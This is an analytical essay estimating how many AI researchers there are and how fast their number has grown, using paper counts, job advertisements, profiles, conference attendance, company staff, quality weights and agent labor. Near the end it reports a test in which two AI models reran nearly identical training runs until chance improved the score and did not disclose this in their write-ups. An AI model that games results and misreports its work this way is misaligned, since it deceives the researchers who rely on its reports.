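The two CSET series can be used to test splicing, because both include 2010 and 2021. In 2021 the newer count was 240,000 and the older one 496,000, a ratio of 0.483. Multiplying the older count for 2010 by that ratio gives 200,000 × 0.483 = 96,600. The newer series has about 88,000 for that year, so the splice is 10% too high. The error is fairly small given that the series differ by a factor of two, but it shows that the ratio between them was not constant.

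The same method can extend the OpenAlex series back to 2010. OpenAlex had 242,740 papers for 2023, up 19.7% from 2022, which implies 202,800 for 2022. CSET's newer series has 242,290 for 2022, so the ratio of OpenAlex's count to CSET's is 0.837. Multiplying CSET's 88,000 papers for 2010 by this ratio gives 73,700. The count then grows 3.5-fold from 2010 to 2024, when it reaches 258,000. Without the adjustment, growth would appear to be only 2.9-fold.

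But 73,700 may be too low, because it implies that the number of papers grew by 11% a year between 2010 and 2013. In CSET's data, AI journal articles grew only modestly in those years. If CSET's total grew by 3% a year, it reached 96,000 in 2013, compared with 102,000 in OpenAlex. Splicing the two series in 2013 would then put the 2010 figure at about 93,000. A reasonable range for 2010 is therefore 74,000 to 93,000.

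Sinick's growth rates also allow estimates for earlier years. At 50% growth every five years from 1995 to 2010, dividing the 2010 count by 1.5³, or 3.4, gives 22,000 to 28,000 papers in 1995. With six doublings between 1965 and 1995, dividing again by 64 gives at most about 430 AI papers in 1965. On these estimates, the yearly number grew at least 600-fold from 1965 to 2024.

Digital Science's count provides a rough check on the spliced series. Digital Science counted 10,000 papers for 2000. Multiplying that by 4.3, the ratio between the two counts in 2024, gives 43,000, compared with 33,000 to 41,000 in the spliced series. The figure for 1965 is much less certain, because databases cover old papers poorly and much early work on pattern recognition appeared in engineering or psychology journals.

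### Converting papers into researcher-years

Two more quantities turn papers into people, and one more turns people into researcher-years:

people = papers × authors per paper ÷ papers per author in a year

researcher-years = people × average share of the year spent on AI research

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that an AI paper has four authors on average, that each author is named on two AI papers a year, and that authors spend half their working time on AI research. The AI Index's 258,000 papers for 2024 would then represent 516,000 people and 258,000 researcher-years. Digital Science's 60,000 papers would represent 120,000 people and 60,000 researcher-years, so the estimates of effort would differ by the same factor of about four as the paper counts.

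The assumptions add to the uncertainty. If each author appears on three papers a year, the larger estimate falls to 172,000 researcher-years, and at 1.5 papers it rises to 344,000. The assumed figures imply half a paper per person per year. Ellis reports 30,000 active AI researchers in China, whose output matched that of the United States, the European Union and Britain combined. If joint papers are ignored, China produced at most half of Digital Science's 60,000 papers, or at most one per active researcher. That limit is compatible with the assumed half a paper, but also with one paper per person, which would halve the estimated number of people.

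Co-authorship causes errors when an estimate uses only part of the formula. Suppose eight researchers work in pairs, and each pair writes one paper a year. They then form two groups of four, and each group writes two papers a year. They still write four papers a year with the same effort, but the number of names on those papers has doubled from 8 to 16. An estimate that only multiplies papers by authors per paper would count 16 researchers. Dividing by papers per author, which has risen from one to two, gives the correct count of eight.

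The formula also treats all authors alike. If nine doctors and one machine-learning specialist wrote a paper on reading X-rays, the formula would count all ten as AI researchers who spend the same average share of their time on AI.

If output per person changes, paper counts give a biased estimate of growth in researcher-years. The number of papers in the AI Index grew 2.5-fold between 2013 and 2024. If papers per researcher-year stayed the same, researcher-years also grew 2.5-fold. If papers per researcher-year rose by 2% a year, because people split results into smaller papers or wrote faster, researcher-years only doubled. If papers per researcher-year fell by 2% a year, because each paper took more experiments, researcher-years grew 3.2-fold. Sinick and his co-author cite studies of science in general that found longer training and larger teams, which suggests that a paper takes more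 work than it used to. It is unclear whether this holds for AI, since free software and shared data have also made many experiments much quicker.

### AI-written papers and unpublished company work

AI writing tools could quickly raise the number of papers each author publishes. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so 2023 and 2024 are the first years in which such tools could have inflated the counts much.

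The AI Index series grew by 7.9% a year from 2013 to 2022. At that rate it would have reached about 236,000 papers in 2024 instead of 258,000. If the earlier growth would otherwise have continued, the inflation was at most roughly 22,000 papers, or 8% of the year's total.

The timing suggests that much of the difference has another cause. The count was already 24,000 papers above the earlier trend in 2023, and growth slowed to 6.3% in 2024 even though more people were using better tools. A rush of interest in the new technology explains this more easily. Papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 13,000 in 2023 to 34,000 in 2024.

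The pattern is more suspicious in computer science outside AI, where the number of papers fell by 9% between 2013 and 2023 and then rose by 10% in 2024 alone. That is what one would expect if writing tools helped people in every specialty publish more. But OpenAlex's records also changed in 2024. The share of AI papers with no known country rose from 21% to 39%, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the database's coverage. If OpenAlex also took in more publications, the total would have risen without anyone writing more. Up to 2024, AI-written papers may have inflated the count of AI papers by several percent, but they cannot explain much of its growth since 2013. The series does not yet include 2025 and 2026, when the tools became far more capable and the effect may have become much larger.

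Publication counts are too low because they leave out unpublished company work. Many company laboratories now publish less often or disclose less, according to Stanford HAI. Companies alone produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2022, 7 from 2023 and 6 from 2024. Yet they built more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, so their research did not shrink in the same way. When company researchers do write up their results, they often post them only as preprints, as CSET found for most of the papers on OpenAI's publications page. Preprint sites and similar repositories held about 62,500 of the AI papers from 2024, so a count limited to journals and conferences would miss much of what companies still disclose.

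Paper counts also understate the effort behind large company projects. Hundreds of people contributed to GPT-4, but OpenAI's technical report on the model, one of the most-cited AI publications of 2023, is a single paper. At the rate used in the example above, all of their work would count as one researcher-year.

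## Counting people

Estimating the number of people from the number of papers requires guessing how much each person publishes, and leaves out company staff who publish nothing. Job advertisements, online profiles, lists of authors and inventors, conference attendance and the staff numbers of single organizations allow a more direct count. Most of these records cover only recent years, and each covers a different group of people.

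### Job advertisements and AI development workers

The figure of 519,000 AI development workers in the United States in March 2026 started from job advertisements. Lightcast, a labor market data company, supplied 484.6 million advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026. Rathinam and Kinoshita trained a program to pick out the advertisements that met CSET's rule.

Specialists first read 1,023 advertisements and labeled 230 as AI development jobs. To label many more without reading each one, the researchers wrote over 60 rough rules. Some rules searched for phrases such as "build machine learning pipelines", and others used a language model's answers to questions about the job's main duties. Software compared the rules' results, estimated which rules were reliable and provisionally labeled 50,000 advertisements. The researchers then trained the final classifier, a simple yes-or-no statistical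 model, on those labels.

In a test on 108 hand-labeled advertisements, the classifier found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs but also accepted 7 of the other 63. The error rate across the whole dataset must be far lower, because 7 in 63 would mean more than 50 million wrong acceptances, and the classifier accepted only 1.6 million advertisements in total. This is presumably because most advertisements are for jobs such as nursing or driving, which are easy to reject. But the test is too small to rule out one wrong acceptance per thousand advertisements, which would add up to about 480,000 errors, or 30% of the jobs counted.

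For 2025, the classifier found 331,445 job advertisements for AI development, about 0.8% of the US total. Their share fell in 2023, when employers advertised fewer technical jobs overall, and has risen since 2024.

Advertisements show vacancies, so Rathinam and Kinoshita needed another step to estimate how many people hold such jobs:

AI development workers = sum over all occupations of (AI share of the occupation's advertisements × people employed in the occupation)

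For example, 52% of data scientist job advertisements were for AI development, so 200,000 data scientists would add 104,000 people to the total. The OECD (2023) had used similar weights to compare its member countries' AI workforces. It defined an AI workforce as people with the skills to develop and maintain AI systems.

The formula is accurate only if AI development makes up the same share of an occupation's jobs as of its advertisements. Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI, and the two shares probably differ when AI jobs grow faster than the rest. Suppose an occupation has 10,000 workers, 1,000 of them in AI development. Over a year, employers replace a tenth of each group and hire 300 additional AI developers. They advertise 400 AI jobs and 900 others, so AI's share of the advertisements is 31%, but its share of the workforce at the end of the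 year is 13%. The formula would give about 3,200 AI developers instead of the actual 1,300.

Conversely, a share averaged over many years of advertisements would be too low for an occupation that has only recently begun to involve AI.

Job advertisements have further weaknesses as evidence, according to CSET. Employers fill some jobs without advertising them and advertise "ghost jobs" that they don't intend to fill. An advertisement's text may come from a personnel department's template or describe an ideal candidate more than the daily work.

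### Why earlier counts were larger

CSET's earlier count reached nearly 28 million workers because it included whole occupations. The same method classifies 80 million job advertisements posted since 2010 as AI jobs, fifty times as many as the new classifier does.

The most common method today counts any job advertisement that asks for at least one skill from a list of AI skills. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarizes AI Index data in which 2.6% of US advertisements mentioned AI skills, about three times CSET's share. Some of the extra advertisements are for jobs that involve using AI tools but not building them. A short list of skills can still give a smaller count than CSET's. For example, CBS News reported a Brookings Institution count of more than 80,000 advertisements that mentioned generative AI skills in 2025, about a quarter of CSET's number.

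Counts of people with AI skills also grow when people rewrite their profiles. CBRE, a property company that ranks North American cities by their technology workers, put the number with AI skills at 751,000 in 2026. The State of AI (2026) points out that this was 131% more than two years earlier, although the technology workforce had grown by only about 3%. The earlier figure must have been about 325,000. Most of the additional 426,000 people probably already had technology jobs and had since learned some AI, or at least added it to their profiles.

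### A search of 3 million consultancy profiles

Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) used a much stricter definition and got a far smaller number. In *How much technical talent is there?*, they looked for people at IT consultancies who could do technical research on AI safety. They screened 2,121 organizations and kept 403 that offered machine-learning services. Those firms had 3,269,000 employees on LinkedIn.

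To be counted, a person had to be able to build and train a language model from scratch, turn a written method into working code, find out why a training run had failed, and follow new research. This excluded most data scientists and most people who only adapt existing models. Two reviewers rated 585 profiles by this standard and accepted 153. Many of the accepted profiles were from AI companies and had been added by the researchers to get enough positive examples.

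The researchers then built six automatic raters and checked them against the human ratings:

- Three keyword filters required a term such as "machine learning". Depending on the filter, they also looked for words typical of the accepted profiles, such as "interpretability", or excluded words typical of the rejected ones, such as "certificate" and "customer".
- Three language models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, read about 250,000 full profiles and accepted or rejected each person.

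The researchers used a statistical model to combine the six answers, assuming that each rater gives every profile a hidden score and accepts profiles that score above a threshold. Scores can be correlated across raters, because language models tend to misjudge the same profiles. The model also included a starting assumption about how common such people are, ranging from 10% of staff at firms with fewer than 100 employees to 0.1% at firms with more than 10,000. Where only keyword totals were available, the researchers simulated individual profiles to match them. They ran the whole calculation 1,000 times with resampled data to get an error range.

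The estimate was 1,121 people, or about one employee in 2,900, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. The 284 smallest firms employed an estimated 166 of these people, who made up 2.6% of those firms' staff, while the 20 largest had about 400 among roughly 3 million employees.

The range is wide because experts are so rare. On the test profiles, the combined method recognized 79% of the experts and correctly rejected 92.6% of everyone else. Wrongly accepting the other 7.4% of more than 3 million employees would produce about 240,000 false positives, far more than any plausible number of real experts. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the share of employees assumed to be experts. A positive rating raises the chance that someone is an expert from 10% to 54% at a small firm, but from 0.1% to only about 1% at a very large one.

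Applying the same method to AI companies shows how strong this effect is. The three language models accepted between 397 and 845 of the 6,500 people listed at OpenAI, but the final estimate was 96. The starting assumption of 1% for a company of that size would have given 65 on its own. For Anthropic, Schons and colleagues had only keyword totals, and their estimate was 9 out of 2,000. They call this implausibly low and attribute it to assumptions designed for consultancies.

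The estimate of 1,121 may be too low for the same reason, though by less, since consultancies do employ few such people. It is evidence that these firms have few of them, but it can't support an estimate for the whole field.

### Authors and inventors

Another way to find AI researchers is through the work they produce. Zeki, a company that tracks technical talent, identifies people from research papers, datasets and new models. Stanford HAI reports Zeki's counts for 21 countries in 2025. The United States had 220,520 authors and inventors, India 50,460, Germany 48,520, the United Kingdom 34,370 and Canada 31,450. All 21 countries together had about 523,000.

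Zeki does not cover China, and its coverage of the rest of East Asia looks poor. It lists only 5,960 people in South Korea, fewer than in Singapore. Yet South Korea had the highest rate of AI patents of any country in 2024, at about 14 per 100,000 inhabitants, or some 7,400 patents. A few prolific inventors could account for some of these, but most patents name more than one inventor, so Zeki probably omits many people.

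The national totals also mix different levels of training. India has more people on the list than the United Kingdom, but about 9,300 of them (19%) have PhDs, compared with about 17,600 (51%) in the United Kingdom. In the United States, about 93,000 (42%) do. A PhD is not necessary for AI research, and many PhD holders do other work, but the comparison shows how much the totals depend on who is counted.

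Ellis reports that China has 30,000 active AI researchers, based on Digital Science's database of publications. This count may not include students and postdoctoral researchers, whom he mentions separately. He also reports that 156 Chinese institutions each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024.

Digital Science appears to have used a much stricter test of who is an active researcher than Zeki did. If its 30,000 for China were comparable with Zeki's 220,520 for the United States, the United States would have seven times as many AI researchers as China. That is very unlikely, because China had 17.8% of the world's AI papers in the AI Index's count for 2024 and the United States had 7.3%. If the number of people on Zeki's list rose in proportion to papers, a similar list for China would have about 540,000 names. This figure is too crude to serve as an estimate, since it ignores differences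 in how much people publish and in how many work at companies.

### Conference attendance

Stanford HAI adds up attendance at major AI conferences for each year since 2010. The total for 2025 was 101,120. NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, had 26,380 attendees, more than a quarter of the total. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, had 11,040, and CVPR, a computer vision conference, had 9,380. IJCAI had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977 and only 2,370 attendees in 2025, so its attendance alone does not show most of the field's growth.

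The 101,120 attendances do not represent 101,120 people, because many researchers go to more than one conference a year:

people = total attendance ÷ average number of conferences per person

Conference attendance is a poor measure of how many researchers there are. If attendees went to an average of 1.5 conferences each, the total attendance would represent 67,000 people, and if they went to three, it would represent 34,000. Some of these people are recruiters, journalists or students who are only considering research, while many researchers attend no major conference in a given year because travel is expensive or they have no paper to present.

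Conference attendance is better evidence of growth when the format stays the same. Stanford HAI's series adds online attendance to in-person attendance, but organizers told Stanford HAI that online attendance is hard to measure. Online conferences also attract people who could not have paid for a flight and a hotel. Attendance at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, jumped in 2021, which Stanford HAI attributes to the conference being online. Comparisons between the pandemic years and earlier or later years therefore mix the effect of the format with real growth.

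The set of conferences changes too. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025) reproduces a version that covered 13 conferences, while the charts in the 2026 edition cover 17. ICCV, a computer vision conference held only in odd years, had 7,730 attendees in 2025, so the total would have risen from 2024 even if attendance at every other conference had stayed the same.

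### Staff at AI companies

Staff counts at individual organizations can show how the companies that build the most advanced AI systems have grown. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the field, has gathered 51 staff figures for leading AI companies from company statements and press reports. For example, it lists 52 employees at OpenAI in 2016. The figure comes from a tax form on which OpenAI reported everyone it had employed during the year, so fewer people may have worked there at any one time.

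OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 later that year, according to The Information, while Anthropic grew from 85 to 300. By August 2025, about 6,500 LinkedIn members listed OpenAI as their employer, about 6,500 listed Google DeepMind, and 2,000 listed Anthropic. LinkedIn figures are not directly comparable with company statements, because the site relies on members to keep their profiles accurate.

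Reported figures also go out of date quickly at companies that grow this fast. Epoch AI points out that a newly published number may already be months old. For the months since the last report, it assumes that staff kept growing at the average rate of the previous half-year.

Anthropic's accounts provide a more recent figure. Its revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 1,206% more than a year earlier, and $6.6 million per employee over the latest 12 months, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The growth rate implies revenue of about $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The total for that year was $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, which leaves about $2.1 billion for the last quarter. Revenue for the 12 months was therefore about $35 billion:

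$35 billion ÷ $6.6 million ≈ 5,300 employees

If Anthropic divided revenue by its average staff over the year, it had more people than this at the end of September. The same calculation for the previous year, when revenue per employee was $1.4 million, gives between 1,800 and 2,100 people, which agrees well with the 2,000 on LinkedIn. Anthropic's staff therefore grew more than 2.5-fold in a year.

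Only some of these employees are researchers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the companies' job openings in early March 2026 by type of work in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The share in sales and related work had risen over the previous year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

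If 12% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees were researchers, it would have about 640 of them. This is probably an underestimate, because sales hiring had only recently risen sharply, so earlier hires were more likely to be in research, and many engineering jobs also contribute to research. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, around 50 of them in research. But advertisements are a weak guide to how many people a company will hire, since one advertisement can lead to ten hires or to none, as Denain and Hutcheson note.

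Staff counts are also not directly comparable across companies. Epoch AI counts everyone at OpenAI, but at Google it counts only the main AI division, whose support staff may work elsewhere in the company.

### AI safety researchers

In a small field, one can count the people at nearly every organization. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* does this for AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. It lists 67 active organizations with 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical research. About 500 more FTEs worked on policy, advocacy and similar subjects. The author's estimates for 2022 were 300 FTEs in technical research and 100 in the other areas.

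The author estimated each organization's size by looking at its staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications, and then making what he calls an intuitive guess. Guessing is hardest for large companies, where safety researchers are a small part of the staff. He lists 40 safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Readers thought some of these numbers were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. The list also leaves out people who work on safety only some of the time, although a true full-time-equivalent (FTE) count would include their hours.

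The new count was 25% higher than the 484 technical FTEs that a model based on the 2022 data had predicted for 2025. Growth may have been faster than expected, but the new list also includes organizations that the old one missed. One reader noticed that the estimates for past years had also risen, and suggested that the latest count might be too low by 50% to 100%. The author replied that part of the revision came from a different assumption about how organizations grow.

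The old model started each organization with one person and added staff steadily. In the new model, every organization has its present size from the start, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010, when it had just been founded. The new model's total for the whole field in 2015 is about 50 FTEs. A reader who remembered that period thought there were at most 30, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. Overestimating the early years makes growth look slower, so the author's estimate of 21% a year is probably too low. Growth between the published estimates for 2022 and 2025 was 26% a year, but that figure may be too high because the 2022 list was less complete.

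### The spread of the estimates

In an early worldwide estimate, the Chinese technology company Tencent put the number of AI researchers and practitioners at 300,000 in 2017. The table lists this estimate alongside more recent counts.

| Who is counted | Place | Year | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in AI-related occupations | United States | 2026 | nearly 28 million | Rathinam and Kinoshita, using CSET's earlier method |
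| Workers with AI skills | North American technology markets | 2026 | 751,000 | CBRE, from The State of AI |
| AI development workers | United States | 2026 | 519,000 | Rathinam and Kinoshita |
| Authors and inventors | 21 countries, without China | 2025 | about 523,000 | Zeki, from Stanford HAI |
| Authors and inventors | United States | 2025 | 220,520 | Zeki, from Stanford HAI |
| Researchers and practitioners | World | 2017 | 300,000 | Tencent |
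| Attendances at major conferences | World | 2025 | 101,120 | Stanford HAI |
| Active researchers | China | reported in 2025 | 30,000 | Ellis |
| Machine-learning research talent | 403 IT consultancies | 2025 | 1,121 (252 to 3,165) | Schons and colleagues |
| Technical AI safety researchers (FTE) | World | 2025 | 604 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |

Even without the occupation count and the counts of small groups, the estimates range from 30,000 to more than half a million. Geography explains little of this range, since some of the largest numbers cover a single country while the conference total is worldwide. The estimates differ mainly because they count different kinds of work. The 519,000 AI development workers include engineers who prepare data, people who deploy finished models, and many managers. Most of them would not be researchers under the OECD's definition.

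Zeki's list is closer to a count of researchers, but it leaves out people at companies that publish little and includes people for whom AI is a side interest. The US figures of 519,000 and 220,520 overlap to an unknown extent, so adding them would count many people twice. Tencent's figure is lower than CSET's figure from nine years later for the United States alone, but the two definitions differ too much to calculate a growth rate.

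Most of these numbers are also headcounts. If the 523,000 people on Zeki's list spend half their working time on AI research, as in the earlier example with papers, they contribute about 260,000 researcher-years a year. Converting the AI Index's papers gave almost the same number, 258,000, but that total included China. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations rely heavily on published work and use the same guess that people spend half their working time on AI research. If they spend a quarter, both totals fall to about 130,000.

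## Adjusting researcher counts for quality

A headcount gives someone who wrote one minor paper the same weight as someone who invented a method the whole field uses. If a small group produces much of the research, the number of researchers can double with only a modest increase in output.

### Lotka's law

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists and physicists. He found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n²:

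authors with n papers = C / n²

C is the number of authors with one paper. For every 100 such authors, about 25 have two papers, 11 have three and one has ten.

The table applies the law to 1,000 authors, none of whom has more than 30 papers. C is then 620.

| Papers per author | Authors | Papers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 620 | 620 |
| 2 | 155 | 310 |
| 3 | 69 | 207 |
| 4 | 39 | 155 |
| 5 | 25 | 124 |
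| 6 to 30 | 92 | 1,062 |
| All | 1,000 | 2,478 |

The most productive tenth consists of the 92 authors in the last group and eight of those with five papers. Together they wrote about 1,100 papers, or 44% of the total. The 620 authors with only one paper together wrote 25%. The top tenth's share depends on the maximum number of papers per author, because without a maximum the formula gives an infinite number of papers. With a maximum of 100, the share is 55%.

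If 1,000 newcomers joined this field and wrote one paper each, the headcount would double but the number of papers would rise only 40%. If the top 100 researchers left instead, the headcount would fall 10% and the number of papers 44%.

Paper counts are an imperfect measure of contribution. A professor named as an author on every paper from a group of twenty looks more productive than any one person could be, and one paper can matter more than a hundred others.

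Unequal output does not distort growth rates as long as the mix of researchers stays the same. But some evidence suggests that the mix changes as a science grows. Sinick and his co-author quote a summary of work by Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, who found in 1961 that the number of scientists had doubled about every 15 years. Measures of higher-quality science doubled every 20 years, and measures of lower-quality science every 10. Over 60 years, these rates give 16-fold growth for scientists in general but only 8-fold growth for the better work. If AI followed the same pattern, which nobody has shown, a raw headcount would overstate its growth since the 1950s by a factor of about two.

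### Three methods of adjustment

Each method below expresses research effort as a number of standard researchers. The choice of standard affects the level of the result but not its growth rate, as long as the standard stays the same.

| Method | Formula | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations or top-venue papers | sum over researchers of (citations to the researcher's work ÷ citations to a standard researcher's work) | Papers, citations and each author's share of the credit | Gives no weight to unpublished company work |
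| Spending divided by wages | research spending ÷ yearly wage of skilled workers | Research budgets and a wage series | Treats higher pay as higher quality |
| Expert ratings or thresholds | sum over grades of (researchers in the grade × weight of the grade) | Expert judgements of a representative sample | Depends on the raters and on where they draw the line |

Citation weights are easy to calculate. If a standard researcher gets 10 citations a year, three people who get 10, 10 and 100 a year count as 12 standard researchers. A simpler version counts only papers at a few leading conferences. Both versions require comparing papers of the same age, since a paper from 2026 has had little time to be cited.

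Authors and editors can also inflate citation counts. Sinick and his co-author quote an analysis of the *Journal of Banking and Finance*, in which excluding the journal's citations to itself lowered its impact factor, a measure of citations per article, from 2.731 to 0.748. For AI, the bigger problem is probably that unpublished company work gets a weight of zero.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), a study of research productivity across the US economy, adjusts for quality without using publication data. It divides research spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers, and calls the result the effective number of researchers. If that average is $100,000, a researcher who earns $300,000 counts as three. The method assumes that employers pay people in proportion to what they contribute.

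As with Project MAC's budget, the method also counts spending on equipment as researchers, and in AI the effect is now very large. A laboratory might pay 100 researchers $500,000 each and spend $150 million on compute. At $100,000 per effective researcher, it would have 2,000 effective researchers based on its whole budget of $200 million, but only 500 based on its payroll.

Expert ratings come closest to measuring ability directly. The search for machine-learning talent at IT consultancies used the simplest kind, a pass/fail threshold, which ignores differences among those who pass, even though these may account for most of the inequality in ability.

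It is also unclear how well a rating based on someone's online profile predicts the quality of their work. In a three-day trial, Schons and colleagues asked eight organizations to add a method for removing knowledge from a language model to an existing program. Five did well enough for at least a conditional recommendation, and three of these scored above 90%. So the best consultancies could do the work, but eight self-selected organizations are too few to check an estimate of 1,121 people. The organizations charged between nothing and $350 an hour. Schons and colleagues kept individual results confidential, so readers can't tell whether the more expensive organizations did better.

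### What very high AI pay measures

Pay for leading AI researchers rose so much in 2025 that the wage method gives absurd results. The New York Times reported that year that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $125 million over four years, then about $250 million after he declined. At a skilled wage of $100,000 a year, he would have counted as about 310 standard researchers under the first offer and 625 under the second, although his ability had not changed.

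The calculation gives similar results for whole companies. Anthropic's operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025 would correspond to 126,500 standard researchers, but the company had about 2,000 employees on LinkedIn that August. Excluding compute and infrastructure reduces the number to 53,000, which is still too high, partly because the remaining expenses include much besides research.

High pay can reflect skill, scarcity or competition between companies. Skill must explain some of it, since companies don't pay average researchers this much, but it cannot explain a rapid rise in the same people's pay. When several companies want to expand at once and few people have trained a very large model, pay rises until some of the companies give up. An offer may also include the value to a company of taking a researcher from a rival and learning what they know about the rival's methods. This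 part of the pay doesn't reflect any addition to the field's research effort. Much of the pay comes in shares, which gain value when investors become more optimistic about the company.

Compute also raises pay, because it makes differences in skill more valuable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use cost more than $9 million for each of the 640 researchers estimated from its job openings. If it had three times as many researchers, the figure would still be about $3 million each. A researcher whose judgement saves a tenth of their share of that compute is worth an extra $300,000 to $900,000 over the six months. The same person at a university with a small cluster would save very little, so pay reflects a researcher's skill multiplied by the resources they control.

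The choice of wage in the denominator determines whether this premium counts as quality. If the pay of 100 researchers doubles from $500,000 to $1 million while the general skilled wage stays at $100,000, dividing their total pay by the general wage gives an adjusted count that doubles from 500 to 1,000. Dividing by the average AI wage keeps the count at 100, the same as the headcount. For 2025 and 2026, the second method gives a more accurate picture of growth, even though it ignores quality. Differences in pay within one company at one time are better evidence of relative skill, because the same shortage affects everyone there.

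### Duplicated effort

Even equally good researchers may not add up. Two groups can run the same experiment without knowing about each other, and the most promising ideas attract more people than they need. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and often represent it as:

effective research effort = N^λ

Effective research effort is N^λ, where N is the number of researchers, adjusted for quality if possible, and λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, researchers don't duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers provide only twice the effective effort, because 4^0.5 = 2, and an 8% annual increase in researchers raises effective effort by 3.9% a year.

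Published estimates of λ vary widely, and most come from patents or economy-wide data. In a study of US patents, Kortum (1993) cites estimates between 0.1 and 0.6 for how strongly patenting responds to research spending. *Stepping on Toes in the Production of Knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many studies and found an average of about 0.2. Quadrupling the number of researchers would raise effective effort by 15% if λ is 0.1, 32% if it is 0.2, and 130% if it is 0.6. In their main results, Bloom and colleagues divide progress by the number of effective researchers, which amounts to setting λ at 1.

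One reason for the disagreement is that duplication looks much like ideas becoming harder to find. If the number of researchers quadruples over 20 years and the yearly number of discoveries only doubles, duplication explains the whole shortfall when λ is 0.5. When λ is 1, each discovery must have become twice as hard. Totals for a single field fit both explanations equally well. Telling them apart requires a change in the number of researchers too sudden for the problems to have changed much.

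Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many effective researchers as in the early 1970s. If λ is 0.5, effective effort rose only about 4.2-fold, and duplication accounts for the rest. Errors in measuring research spending usually make estimates of λ too low.

For AI, the result also depends on whether the formula is applied to each laboratory separately or to all of them together. With λ at 0.5, one laboratory of 400 people has an effective effort of 20, while four laboratories of 100 have 10 each, or 40 in total if their work does not overlap. Competing AI companies work on similar problems and keep many results secret, so they probably repeat much of each other's work. The formula should therefore cover all of them together, and λ may well be lower now than when the same companies published most of their research.

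### AI agents as research labor

Until recently, all research labor was human. In 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, took over a substantial part of the work at the leading companies. OpenAI has published two sets of measurements, one in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and the other in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026).

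In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. These rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so part of the improvement may come from changes in what they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

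By the OECD's definition, much of this work would make a person a technician rather than a researcher. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The distinction was becoming less clear by November, when one researcher credited an agent with key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test at Epoch AI of whether AI models can carry out complete research projects. They gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training technique. They compared the results with a recent human invention that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a more generous reading. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave a better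 score, and their write-ups did not make this clear.

The two newer models that Owen and Bye tested had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. They still did not fully match it.

A separate experiment gave a similar result. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, AI agents received six days and a $3,000 budget to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They ran hundreds of experiments without help, but the papers' authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most other tests use narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

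Three projects are too few to set a quality weight for agents, and reaching 15% of one method's gain does not make an agent equivalent to 0.15 of a researcher. The projects do show that a high success rate on tasks of a few hours does not carry over to whole projects, and that people have to spend time checking what agents report.

#### Counting agents as labor

The most direct count uses running time, measured in agent-workdays, which OpenAI defines as eight hours of work by one agent. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. In October it was using 5.7 per researcher per calendar day, Infobae reports. If people work five days a week, that is about eight agent-workdays for each human workday.

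The human time that agents save is a better measure of their contribution than the hours they run, because an agent and a person do different amounts of work in an hour. If researchers delegate 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, and agents complete 46, they save 138 hours. If someone spends 20 minutes checking each of the 100 results, the saving falls to about 105 hours.

In OpenAI's survey of its own staff, researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team to keep their agents for three months. If taken literally, this means 60 people with agents are as good as 100 without, so agents add the equivalent of two-thirds of a person to each researcher. Since there are about eight agent-workdays per human workday, one agent-workday would be worth about a twelfth of a human one. This is only a rough guide, because the question was hypothetical and a team can manage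 without colleagues for three months more easily than for good. But it suggests that counting running time as labor exaggerates the agents' contribution severalfold.

Agents may also duplicate each other's work more than people do, because copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas. Two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times. With λ at 0.5, four agents working on the same open problem would provide the effort of two, though agents on different tasks need not overlap.

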